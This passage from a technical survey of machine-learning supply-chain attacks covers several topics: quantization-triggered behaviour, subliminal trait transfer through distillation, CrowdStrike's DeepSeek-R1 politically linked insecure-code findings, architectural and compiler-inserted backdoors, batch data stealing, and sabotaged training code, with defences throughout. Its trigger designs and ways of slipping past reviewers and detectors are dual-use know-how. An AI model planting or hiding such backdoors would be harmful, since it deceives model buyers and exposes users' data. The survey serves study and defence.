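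In this scenario, an honest volunteer compresses the model with a program that has not been tampered with, but still becomes the supplier of a malicious file. The people who use that file may never have run the original. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) instead assumes, like the 2024 study, that users download the full-precision model and compress it themselves. The 2026 paper changes how the attacker trains the model, both when planting the behaviour and when hiding it.

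Adding a little random noise to the parameters before quantization can defeat the attack because it pushes many of them across a rounding boundary. In the 2024 experiments on Phi-2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised the share of secure code after compression from 18.5% to 97.5% without lowering the model's score on a coding test. A tenth of that noise left the share at 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model's coding. The right amount varies by model. In the 2025 study, a Qwen model needed 0.001, but Llama 3.1 needed only 0.0001 and was losing ability at 0.001. The researchers found these values by trial and error and offer no rule for choosing one.

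Testing the compressed model is simpler because there is no secret trigger to guess, but the tester still has to check the right behaviour. General benchmarks are not enough, because the quantized models in both studies often scored almost as well as the originals on knowledge and coding tests while writing insecure code. Egashira and colleagues also recommend that model hubs test compressed versions, and wrote in 2024 that popular sites did no such testing.

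### Traits passed on through unrelated text

A buyer might avoid the supplier's parameters by training its own model (the student) on text written by the supplier's model (the teacher). This is called distillation. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up its teacher's traits even from text unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeat the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instruct the teacher to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything other than numbers and separators. They then fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats much more often than before fine-tuning.

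Cloud's explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters, and a very small model can illustrate it. Suppose output = a × first input + b × second input, and both models start with a = 1 and b = 1. Raising the teacher's a to 1.2 gives it a trait: its output for the input (1, 0) goes from 1 to 1.2. The student's training never uses that input. It only moves the student's output for (1, 1) toward the teacher's, which is 2.2. The student's output starts at 2, so training raises its a and b by 0.1 each. Its output for (1, 0) is now 1.1, which means it has acquired half of the trait.

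A student that started with a = 0.7 and b = 1.8 would output 2.5 for (1, 1). Training would lower both parameters by 0.15, and its output for (1, 0) would fall from 0.7 to 0.55, further from the teacher's. According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Cloud's group proved a general version of the first case under certain conditions and, in experiments, found no transfer between models with independent starting points. That suggested the simple precaution of distilling only into a model from a different family.

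The precaution no longer looks safe. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the starting parameters, the order and content of the pretraining data, the model size and the architecture, and found that teacher and student did not need to share any of them for subliminal learning to occur. The experiments used base language models, which had not yet been trained as chat assistants.

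Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They trained students by adding an adapter of limited rank to each matrix. A rank-8 adapter, for example, is the sum of eight rank-one changes like those in ROME. The effect strengthened and then weakened as they increased the rank, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as during fine-tuning, but in only 13% when it had none. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect does not require adapters. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of models.

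This method would appeal to an attacker because each line of the training data is only a list of numbers, so a filter has nothing to detect. But these experiments passed on a fondness for an animal, which is very different from a command that runs only after a trigger. An attacker would also have to predict the buyer's training method and prompt. The attack would count as data poisoning in this report, because the buyer itself trains on the corrupt examples.

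### DeepSeek-R1 and the question of intent

Researchers planted all the behaviour described so far in this section. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, published by the security company CrowdStrike in November 2025, describes a case whose origin is much less clear. CrowdStrike examined DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. It ran the model directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add.

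The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of who the code was for, such as a financial institution based in Tibet. They sent every prompt five times, and another language model rated the security of the answers. Without any description, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

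Each description received 250 answers, so the sampling error on the second figure is nearly three percentage points (√(0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.028). The true error is probably larger, because five answers to the same task tend to resemble one another. With 121 descriptions, chance alone would push a few well above the average. But chance is unlikely to explain everything, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several related subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. The rating model was also imperfect, agreeing with a human reviewer about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 answers.

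Two other observations are harder to attribute to chance. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a complete plan for the task in its reasoning, then refused in one line. When CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community, R1 built one whose administration page was open to anybody. Repeated attempts always had severe flaws, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones.

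CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the result and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. The news site VentureBeat went further, writing that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" Chinese regulation. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to follow them may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. Other researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike suggests that something similar happened here, and that the negative association lowered the quality of the code.

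The same pattern of answers could come from a deliberate backdoor, from this kind of side effect, or from web text that an outsider tampered with before DeepSeek collected it. The size of the effect does not show which. Hubinger's team produced far more insecure code when they planted the behaviour deliberately, which makes a rise from 19% to 27.2% look like an accident, but a supplier who wanted deniability might prefer a small effect. Evidence of intent would have to come from outside the model, for example from DeepSeek's training data, its instructions to staff or the people who did the work. Without it, nobody can say whether R1 is a poisoned model in the sense used here, which requires an attacker who chose the behaviour.

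Whatever its cause, such a bias can spread to other models through ordinary distillation. DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, on answers written by R1, and CrowdStrike found that it often had even stronger biases than R1. The answers may have displayed the bias openly, so this is not evidence of subliminal learning. CrowdStrike recommends that companies using any model to write code test it in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks would not include the words that made the difference here.

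## A backdoor built into the architecture

A buyer can remove a backdoor in a model's parameters by discarding them all and training the same architecture from scratch on trusted data. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) designed a backdoor to survive this retraining by putting it in the architecture, which the buyer keeps.

Suppose the bank downloads only a formula and sets the parameters itself, using its own records:

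> score = a × income + b × debt + c + 1,000 × t

As before, t is 1 when the loan amount is exactly $7,013 and 0 otherwise. The attacker has fixed the calculation of t and the number 1,000 in the formula, so training adjusts only a, b and c. If no past loan was for $7,013, t is 0 on every record and the extra term does not affect training. The bank ends up with the same a, b and c as it would have without the extra term, but its program approves practically any application for $7,013.

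The attacker only has to change the file that defines the architecture, which takes less access than running code on the buyer's machine. Bober-Irizar and colleagues point out that developers often copy such files from open-source projects. Well-known architectures such as ResNet already circulate in several versions with small, apparently innocent differences, so another might go unnoticed.

### The added path and the detector

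The researchers explain their design using AlexNet, an image classifier. Its first layers slide filters over the picture, a pooling step shrinks the result to a 6-by-6 grid, and the last layers turn the grid into a label. The researchers added a connection that carries the original picture straight to the pooling step. A detector there checks for the trigger and adds its result to the grid.

The detector has to take the original picture as input because the attacker doesn't know what parameters the buyer's training will produce, and so can't predict what the trigger will look like after several layers. For the same reason, the detector contains no learned parameters of its own.

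The trigger is a small checkerboard of black and white pixels in a corner of the picture. For each patch of 3 by 3 pixels, the detector multiplies a measure of whiteness by a measure of blackness:

> detector = average of (e^x − 1)^10 × average of (e^(−x) − 1)^10

Here x is a pixel's brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white. The constants come from a simpler detector in the same paper, which looked for a white square and could react to any white area in a photograph. Requiring black and white together makes false alarms much rarer:

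| Patch | Whiteness | Blackness | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All white | 224.4 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| Checkerboard, five white and four black pixels | 124.7 | 99.7 | about 12,400 |

The detector therefore adds zero or very little to the grid on most pictures, but on a picture with the trigger it adds a number so large that it overwhelms the last layers. The small values matter because, if the detector reacts often during training, the ordinary parameters can learn to compensate, for example by computing the same quantity and subtracting it.

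### Direct use, fine-tuning and retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their backdoor with BadNets, which poisons the training data, and with the handcrafted backdoors that Hong and colleagues wrote into finished parameters. They measured triggered accuracy, the share of images with the trigger that a model still classifies correctly, so a low figure is good for the attacker. They trained 50 models for each attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. From the models with a clean accuracy of at least 75%, they kept the one in which the trigger did the most relative damage. A real attacker could do the same before publishing a model.

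| Route | What the attacker changes | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | Training data | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | Finished parameters | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | Architecture | 80.2% | 10.0% |

A triggered accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. If the buyer uses the model as delivered, the architectural backdoor has practically no advantage over BadNets.

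The differences appeared when the buyer changed the model. In the fine-tuning test, the attacker published a classifier of German traffic signs, and the buyer fine-tuned it on about 3,000 photographs of Belgian ones. The handcrafted backdoor was gone after one pass through the new data, the BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and the architectural one remained. The comparison did not include backdoors trained to survive fine-tuning, such as those of Kurita and colleagues, which might have lasted longer than the BadNets one.

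Such training would not have helped in the last test, in which the buyer replaced every parameter with a random value and trained the network on a different task, recognising 12 celebrities. The trigger then affected the BadNets and handcrafted networks no more than it affected a clean one. In the network with the architectural backdoor, it cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing. In the paper's examples, that network identified photographs of four people as Will Smith. It was also somewhat less accurate than a clean network on ordinary faces, so the detector had some effect even without the trigger.

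With this design, the attacker can make the network give a wrong answer but can't choose or predict which one, because that depends on parameters that don't exist yet. In the version of their paper published in 2023, Bober-Irizar and colleagues describe a targeted variant that adds the signal to a single output neuron. It produced the chosen label every time, even after the network was retrained from scratch. But an output layer that treats one label differently from the others is much easier to spot.

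A buyer who draws a diagram of the architecture can also see the path from the input, and can reject any design in which the original picture bypasses the early layers. This is harder when the architecture comes from an automated search, since such designs are often irregular even without a backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that these searches can conceal malicious logic. But when Bober-Irizar's group used an automated search to find backdoored architectures, the trigger barely affected accuracy, and fine-tuning removed the effect within a few epochs.

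### A detector for any trigger

The original detector could recognise only checkerboards, and training sometimes disabled it. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed both restrictions. Their starting point was a logical operation called NAND, which returns 0 if both of its inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Ordinary arithmetic is enough to build it:

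> NAND(p, q) = sign((1 − p) + (1 − q))

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero. If p and q are both 1, the sum and the result are both 0. If either is 0, the sum is positive and the result is 1. An attacker can combine NANDs into any rule, as with the neurons in Hong's backdoors, but this detector needs no learned parameters.

Banning this combination of operations would not help much. A computer search found 1,067 exact ways to build NAND from four standard operations, and thousands more approximate ones.

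Langford and colleagues also designed backdoors whose structure guarantees that they survive any amount of training. In one version, the architecture multiplies the network's output by 1 − t. On ordinary inputs t is 0, so the output doesn't change. When the trigger appears t is 1, so the output is zero whatever the parameters are. Training can't correct this even if the buyer's data contain the trigger, because training adjusts parameters according to how they affect the error, and they have no effect on it when the trigger is present.

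The group sorted possible designs into 12 types, according to how the backdoor detects the trigger, how the signal travels through the network, and whether the attacker can choose which wrong answer the model gives. They built all 12 into an image classifier. Each worked on 100% of triggered images, with no loss of accuracy on images without the trigger. Half needed nine extra lines of code or fewer. Eleven slowed the model by between 3.5% and 8%, and the twelfth made it more than a hundred times slower.

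When the researchers trained a clean and a backdoored architecture with the same random numbers, the parameters were identical down to the last bit, so inspecting them could not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can also add a precise detector to a finished model, because parameters trained for the original architecture work equally well in the altered one. A buyer might therefore receive the genuine parameters of a popular model inside an altered architecture.

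### Whether reviewers notice

Langford and colleagues tested whether people would spot such changes in the code. They recruited 11 students and researchers from a university computer science department, five of them doctoral candidates. In the first part, each participant looked at pairs of architectures for a minute apiece and said which they preferred. When one of the pair had a backdoor, participants chose it 33% of the time. They gave coding style, simplicity and familiarity as their reasons, and either did not mention the backdoors or dismissed them. The 33% figure is weak evidence of whether people sense that something is wrong, because the two architectures in each pair were different and participants might have preferred one for other reasons.

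In the second part, the researchers explained what an architectural backdoor was and gave participants two minutes to search each file. Participants found 37% of the backdoors, but also reported something suspicious in 40% of the clean files. The most common false alarm was standard code that downloads pretrained parameters from a web address. Results varied between files, from one success in eight attempts to four in five. One backdoor used Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look like an "x", so several variables appeared to be the same one. Few participants found it, even though the editing program displayed a warning about these letters.

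Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal because the study was so small. Two minutes is far less than a professional audit would take, although it may be more than most people spend on a file they download. In January 2024 the researchers gave the same six backdoored files to two chatbots. Google's Bard found about half of the backdoors, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 found almost none. Both models are long out of date, so these results don't show what a current model would find.

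A reviewer can narrow the search because the backdoor's detector needs information that the attacker can interpret without knowing the parameters. Few places in a network provide it, among them the original input and the final output. Some of the study's backdoors read only the output, so rejecting every extra path from the input would have missed them. Langford and colleagues recommend tracing both signals through the code and checking the final computational graph, although large, legitimate graphs can also look suspicious.

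They also tested a remedy that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The buyer adds a small trainable layer before the network and another after it. The first layer alters the input so that the trigger no longer matches the pattern the detector was built to recognize. In their tests this disrupted the backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but they call the protection partial. The malicious logic is still there, and some unknown input would presumably activate it.

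### The same logic in exported models

Developers often export a finished model as a computational graph, for example in ONNX, a format that many programs can read. The security company HiddenLayer announced in *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* (2024) that an attacker could insert malicious logic into such a graph, a technique it calls ShadowLogic. In *Persistent Backdoors* (2025), the company's researchers Ring and Divyanshu tested the technique on a network that detects people in camera images. A red square in the corner of an image made the network's output indicate that nobody was there. The backdoor worked on 100% of test images, before and after the researchers fine-tuned the network on clean data, and survived conversion to two other formats.

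After fine-tuning, a network with a backdoor planted by training missed the person in 36% of triggered images, down from 74%. HiddenLayer's researchers describe this as more than halving the backdoor's effectiveness, but the unmodified network also missed the person in 36% of those images, so fine-tuning had in effect removed the backdoor. HiddenLayer sells a scanner that looks for changes to a model's architecture, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its result agrees with the academic experiments. *ShadowLogic* (Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, 2025) applied the technique to language models but did not test whether it survived fine-tuning. *Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026) extended it to models that use external tools.

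Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, attacked models that answer questions about images. Their altered architecture adds a fixed list of numbers, s, to the model's internal state whenever a trigger word appears:

> new state = state + s × t

The researchers computed s by averaging the model's internal state over requests that it refused, then subtracting the average over harmless requests. Adding s pushes the model towards refusing. Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters, refused every harmless question containing the trigger, and LLaVA-1.5 refused at least 98.7%. Accuracy without the trigger did not change. The trigger in this test was the common word "image", so a real attacker would need a rarer one. For image generators, the researchers used a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "o".

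This attack probably depends more on the model's parameters than Langford's does. The detector would survive retraining from scratch, but s is a direction specific to one trained model. In a newly trained model, s would probably disturb the answers without causing refusals.

### Reading other users' answers

In all these attacks, the trigger changes the answer to the request that contains it. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that an altered architecture can also affect other people's requests. To make full use of their hardware, companies that run models usually process requests from several users together in a batch. The requests pass through the same operations, but their data should never mix.

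Suppose the bank's program scores two applications at once. An altered architecture could return the second applicant's score to the first applicant whenever the first application is for $7,013. An attacker who submits that application would learn the other applicant's score, while the other applicant would still receive the correct score and notice nothing. Copying in the opposite direction would give the other applicant the attacker's score.

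Küchler and colleagues built both versions into Gemma-2B, a language model from Google. Together, the two versions required 19 extra operations in a graph of more than 4,000 and added 8 kilobytes to a 5.7-gigabyte file. The copying always works when the trigger appears, because it doesn't depend on anything the model has learned.

Copying answers doesn't reveal what the other user asked, so the researchers used a third attack to make the model repeat that user's question in its answer. The attack pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction, much as Briglia and colleagues did later. With the best choice of layer, three language models repeated the question on 88% to 100% of test inputs, compared with 5% to 8% without the attack.

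The attacker can't choose whose requests share a batch, so spying on one particular person would be difficult. It is easier to eavesdrop on whoever is in the batch. Küchler and colleagues think that code reviews may deter employees of leading AI companies from planting such a backdoor. They see a greater risk in third parties who convert popular models to other formats and redistribute them.

### Proving that users' data stay separate

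To rule out backdoors of this kind, Küchler and colleagues analyse the computational graph before anyone runs it. They give each user in the batch a number and trace which users' data could influence each value in the calculation.

Listing every user who could have influenced each value would take too much memory, so the check stores only the lowest and highest of their user numbers. When an operation combines two values, the result takes the lower of the two minimums and the higher of the two maximums. Parameters belong to no user and leave these labels unchanged.

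| Operation | Label of the result |
|---|---|
| Multiply user 3's income by a parameter | (3, 3) |
| Add user 3's income to user 3's debt | (3, 3) |
| Return user 5's score to user 3 if user 3 asks for $7,013 | (3, 5) |

A label such as (3, 5) shows that data from different users have mixed. Later operations can't hide this, because they can only lower the minimum or raise the maximum. If every value in each user's output carries only that user's number, the graph keeps the users separate.

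The resulting proof covers every possible input of the size examined. The check works even if the trigger is unknown, because the route between two users is part of the graph even when nobody activates it. Backdoors that change only the answer to the attacker's own request don't mix users' data, so the check doesn't detect them, and Langford's designs could pass it.

The proof also assumes that the server assembles batches and returns answers correctly, and that the compiler translates the graph faithfully into the program that runs. It does not cover information that leaks through timing. Each check applies to only one input size, and an attacker could hide a route that exists only for other sizes, so the operator would have to check every size in use. The check also needs a rule for every type of operation in the graph, and new types keep appearing.

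Real leaks can occur in the parts that are assumed to be correct in the proof. In 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching error showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) recounts this incident and describes a system that analyses the programs in advance and also tracks users' data while the server is running.

### Leaks that nobody planted

Küchler and colleagues ran their check on 1,680 model files from a collection of ONNX models on Hugging Face. Even the largest took less than half an hour. The check proved 361 models safe for the input size tested and found leaks in 269. It was inconclusive for the other 1,050, so the total number of models with leaks is unknown.

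The 269 files showed no sign of an attacker. The cause was dynamic quantization, which lowers the precision of a model's intermediate values while it runs. The operation finds the smallest and largest values in the whole batch and divides the range between them into 255 steps. If all values lie between 0 and 1, each step is about 0.004. If one user's request adds a value of 10, each step becomes about 0.04 and everyone's values round differently, so that user's data influence other users' answers.

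Küchler and colleagues thought this leak might be difficult to exploit, but less than a year later *Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) showed how to do it. The attacker shares a batch with the victim and records tiny changes in the probabilities that the model gives for the attacker's own text. The attacker then tries possible words on another copy of the model until one reproduces the same changes. In tests with two requests per batch, this recovered 99.6% to 100% of the victim's tokens. Larger batches and varied hardware would make the attack harder in practice.

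Foerster and colleagues found the risky setting in four widely used software packages, and in three of them it was the default for at least one type of quantization. Calculating a separate range for each token removes the leak, and many language-model servers already do this because it also gives more accurate results.

The 269 files are not poisoned models in the sense used here, because there is no evidence that anyone made them leak deliberately. But a malicious supplier could presumably choose the same setting on purpose. A reviewer would then find only a standard operation that many honest developers also use.

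## Compromised training code, libraries and compilers

An organisation that designs its own architecture and trains the model on its own data still uses other people's code to do so. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) that industrial projects combine open-source code from dozens of contributors with modules from commercial vendors. They planted backdoors by changing only the code that calculates the model's error during training.

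### A backdoor in the error calculation

The training program calculates the model's error on one batch of examples at a time. The attacker's code makes copies of some examples, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the label the attacker wants. It then calculates a second error on these copies and mixes the two:

> total error = α × (ordinary error) + (1 − α) × (backdoor error)

The rest of the program reduces this total as it would any other error. A bank with clean loan records could therefore train its own network to approve every application for $7,013. The false records exist only in memory during the calculation, so inspecting the dataset would not reveal them.

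Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. The attacker needs to know only the task, the general type of data and the likely architectures. But without seeing the training run, it is hard to choose α. If α is too high, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too low, the model doesn't learn its proper task. The malicious code therefore recalculates α during training to make the combined gradient as short as possible.

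Suppose a model has two parameters, the slopes of its ordinary error are (2, 0), and those of its backdoor error are (−1, 1). Training moves the parameters against the combined slopes, and the last two columns show how far each error falls per unit of learning rate:

| α | Combined slopes | Fall in ordinary error | Fall in backdoor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

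With equal weights, this step does not reduce the backdoor error. The shortest combination, at α = 0.4, reduces both errors equally. The benefit can be modest in practice. In a test with two backdoors in one model, clean accuracy was 94.5% with fixed equal weights and 96.0% with the automatic method.

The researchers tried the attack on several tasks:

| Task | Trigger | Effect of the trigger | Clean accuracy without and with the attack | Backdoor accuracy without and with the attack |
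|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects | One pixel | Model answers "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel pattern | Model multiplies the digits | 95.8%, 96.0% | 1%, 95% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | Model identifies four particular people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name "Ed Wood" | Model answers "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

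The face counter shows that a backdoor can give a model a new function as well as cause mistakes. Someone who sees only its published head counts could learn whether one of the four people was present. The attacker needs no access to the input for the film-review backdoor, because anyone who mentions the director activates it.

When the paper appeared, the tests in three popular training libraries checked the shape of the calculated error but not its value. The attack slows training and uses more memory, but users would notice only if they knew the normal figures. The attacker can also limit the extra work to a tenth of the batches, or to the end of training. Adding a third term to the total error can train the model to look normal to backdoor detectors. In the paper's experiments, this reduced accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.9 percentage points.

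As a defence, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose checking the computational graph of the training step. Calculating the backdoor error takes an extra pass through the network, which adds a branch to the graph. An expert would approve the correct graph once, and the training program would compare each step's graph with the approved one. It would check every step because the attack can work even if it runs only occasionally. This defence assumes that the attacker controls only the error calculation. Someone who controls the whole library could presumably switch off the comparison too.

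### Genuine examples in a malicious order

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues left every example and label intact and changed only how the training program drew them. Training normally uses a random order. The order matters because each example changes the parameters that the next one adjusts.

Suppose a parameter starts at 0, and each loan record moves it halfway towards the value that suits that record. If the first record's value is 0 and the second's is 1, the parameter ends at 0.5. In the reverse order, it ends at 0.25. Over thousands of steps, an attacker can use such differences to push the parameters towards harmful values by choosing the order of the records.

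The malicious code could be in the program that draws the batches, the operating system or the storage system. The code trains a separate small model on the same data and uses it to estimate which examples are difficult for the victim's model. It then sorts the examples, for instance from easy to hard.

On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a normally trained classifier reached 90.5% accuracy. When the attacker changed only the order of the batches, accuracy fell to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker moved individual examples between batches, accuracy never exceeded 31%, and it peaked during the first pass through the data, while the attacker was still collecting examples. Changing the order of the batches had almost no effect on a classifier of news articles. In one test on photographs, interference during the tenth pass alone left accuracy about three percentage points lower 90 passes later.

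Ordinary testing would probably reveal sabotage on this scale. A backdoor is harder to plant this way, because no genuine example contains the trigger. But training adds up the slopes from all the examples in a batch, and different batches can have similar totals. Shumailov and colleagues calculated the total that a batch of poisoned images would produce, then searched random selections of genuine images for one with a similar total.

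The best trigger produced the attacker's label on 91% of images when the attacker had access to the victim's model. Ordinary data poisoning reached 99.7%, and a clean model gave that label 11% of the time. Without access to the model, the attack reached between 49% and 68%, depending on the batch size. These triggers were conspicuous, altering 30% of the image, and another trigger of the same size worked at most 34% of the time. The backdoor attack also repeats some genuine examples and omits others instead of only reordering them, so a record of how often the program used each example might expose it.

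### Manipulated randomness

Many developers train networks with dropout, which randomly switches off some of a layer's neurons, often half, at each training step to keep the network from relying too heavily on a few. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) replaced this random selection with a malicious one. Their code still switched off the expected number of neurons and calculated the remaining values correctly, so checking each operation's inputs and outputs would not reveal a fault.

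A crude version, which always ignored the first half of each batch, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 82.8% to 79.4%. Switching off the most active neurons reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. The attacker can also target one category by switching off the neurons for all of its examples. On photographs in 100 categories, this left the network unable to recognise any apples, while its overall accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 59.7%.

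The subtlest version separates a tenth of the layer's neurons and trains them only on a few pictures of apples. Those neurons then push the finished network towards "apple" whatever the picture shows. In the best of five attempts, only 47.1% of the pictures the network labelled as apples were apples, down from 81.7%. Its overall accuracy was 61.2%, within the normal range. The same attack had little effect on a network that reads handwritten digits.

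Yuan and colleagues give the example of a social media company whose filter starts to label inappropriate images as harmless. Because the attack needs no trigger, it is sabotage of one category rather than a backdoor. A developer who checks each category separately could notice it but would struggle to prove an attack, since a genuinely random choice could have selected the same neurons. The researchers suggest using random numbers that come with a cryptographic proof of how the program generated them.

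Later work considers the random number generator. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) found exploitable weaknesses in how open-source machine-learning libraries handle randomness, and warns that a compromised library could also manipulate it deliberately. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on the generator used by diffusion models, which create images from random noise. Inspecting or fine-tuning the model's parameters is unlikely to reveal such an attack because the parameters are clean.

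NIST's taxonomy suggests verifying training code with methods adapted from other fields, such as those that check cryptographic protocols, but warns that the random and non-deterministic behaviour of machine learning makes this especially difficult. Most ordinary programs give the same answer when run twice, but two untampered training runs on the same data usually produce different parameters, so a difference is not evidence of tampering. Starting the random number generator from the same value removes some of this variation, but a GPU may still add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

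### A compiler that adds the backdoor

Even if the training code has not been tampered with, the bank may need to compile the finished model before running it. A compiler translates the model's computational graph into efficient instructions for a particular chip, such as the one in a phone. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler for AI models, so that it added a backdoor during this translation.

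Their compiler inserts a detector and a rule that replaces the model's answer if the trigger is present:

> output = (1 − t) × model's answer + t × attacker's answer

Here t is the same trigger signal as in the architectural backdoors, but the bank's architecture file is clean. So are the data and the trained parameters, because the backdoor doesn't exist until the bank compiles the model. Retraining doesn't help if the bank uses the same compiler again, but compiling the original model with a clean compiler would avoid the backdoor.

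In text, the trigger is the spacing between repeated uses of a word such as "and". With seven uses and nine possible spacings for each, there are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, patterns. The pattern the researchers chose did not occur in Wikipedia. In one example, a filter for harmful text accepted a threat to blow up buses because the spacing of the "and"s matched the trigger. In images, the trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values that can either match the background or differ from it by one brightness level, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

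The backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs and didn't affect accuracy on clean ones. This is less surprising than it would be for a trained backdoor, because the compiler writes the rule directly into the program. Tests of the compiled model would reveal the backdoor only if they included the trigger pattern.

A specialist could look for the attack in the compiled program. When Clifford and colleagues translated one such program back into readable code, they found about 600 extra lines in a part that normally had 12,000. Some function names hinted at what the extra lines did, but an attacker who distributes a compiled model could remove those names. The researchers consider detection impractical unless the inspector already knows about the attack.

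They also suggest running the model twice, once on the original input and once with a little random noise added. The noise would break the trigger, so a large difference between the answers would be suspicious. This doubles the computation, and a better trigger could survive the noise. The researchers therefore advise users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and proprietary compilers they cannot verify. For open-source compilers, somebody has to review each contribution line by line, because the malicious code contains none of the errors that automatic security tools look for.

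### A correct compiler that activates a backdoor

A supplier can exploit compilation without tampering with the compiler. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built models whose trigger does nothing until the buyer compiles them with an official, unmodified compiler. The attack resembles the quantization attacks described earlier, but it relies on the compiler reordering the calculations instead of on reducing the precision of the parameters.

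Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, and the answer is 100. If it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4), it rounds 100.8 to 101. A neuron that computes max(0, total − 100) then outputs 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, and later layers can respond to that difference.

Real computers keep many more digits, and the differences Chen's group measured in ordinary models were smaller than a millionth. To exploit such small differences, they took three steps:

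1. Design a trigger that produces unusually large values at an early layer of the network.
2. Set the thresholds of neurons in that layer so that, as far as possible, they activate only when the trigger is present and the model has been compiled.
3. Train the later layers to give the attacker's answer when those neurons activate, and the correct answer otherwise.

The group tested six image classifiers with three compilers, on CPUs and GPUs. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as chance. Afterwards, it did so on at least 96.6% of images. Each model's compiled and uncompiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of images without the trigger, so comparing them on a standard test set would not have revealed the backdoor. Four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models. The attack's success rate reached 99% on two language models that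 classify text or code.

The attacker needs some idea of how the buyer will compile the model, since a backdoor prepared for one compiler only sometimes works with another. The attacker can also use this dependence to target buyers with a particular setup. One model's backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with a particular compiler on a GPU, but no better than chance in the five other settings. A buyer could run the compiled and uncompiled models on every live input and look for disagreements, but this would cancel much of the speed gained by compiling.

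Chen and colleagues also looked for inputs, which they call natural triggers, on which a model's prediction changes after compilation. They found them for 31 of 100 popular models from Hugging Face, although nobody is known to have tampered with those models. This is weaker evidence of danger than their planted backdoors, because they searched for inputs on which a model scored two answers almost equally, so a tiny rounding difference could decide the result.

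Other software can interfere while the model is running. *(A)iSpy* (2026) studies malicious add-ons for programs such as ONNX Runtime, which let outside packages help optimise and execute a model. A developer might install one to speed up a model. Küchler and colleagues cite 2025 work by Gao and colleagues in which a compromised framework or coding environment edits the model.

### What attackers have done with real libraries

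In these experiments, researchers used compromised software to change what a model did. Known attacks on AI libraries have had more conventional aims. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* lists one from December 2022, when an attacker hijacked a dependency of PyTorch, a leading library for building and training models. A dependency is a package that another program needs to work.

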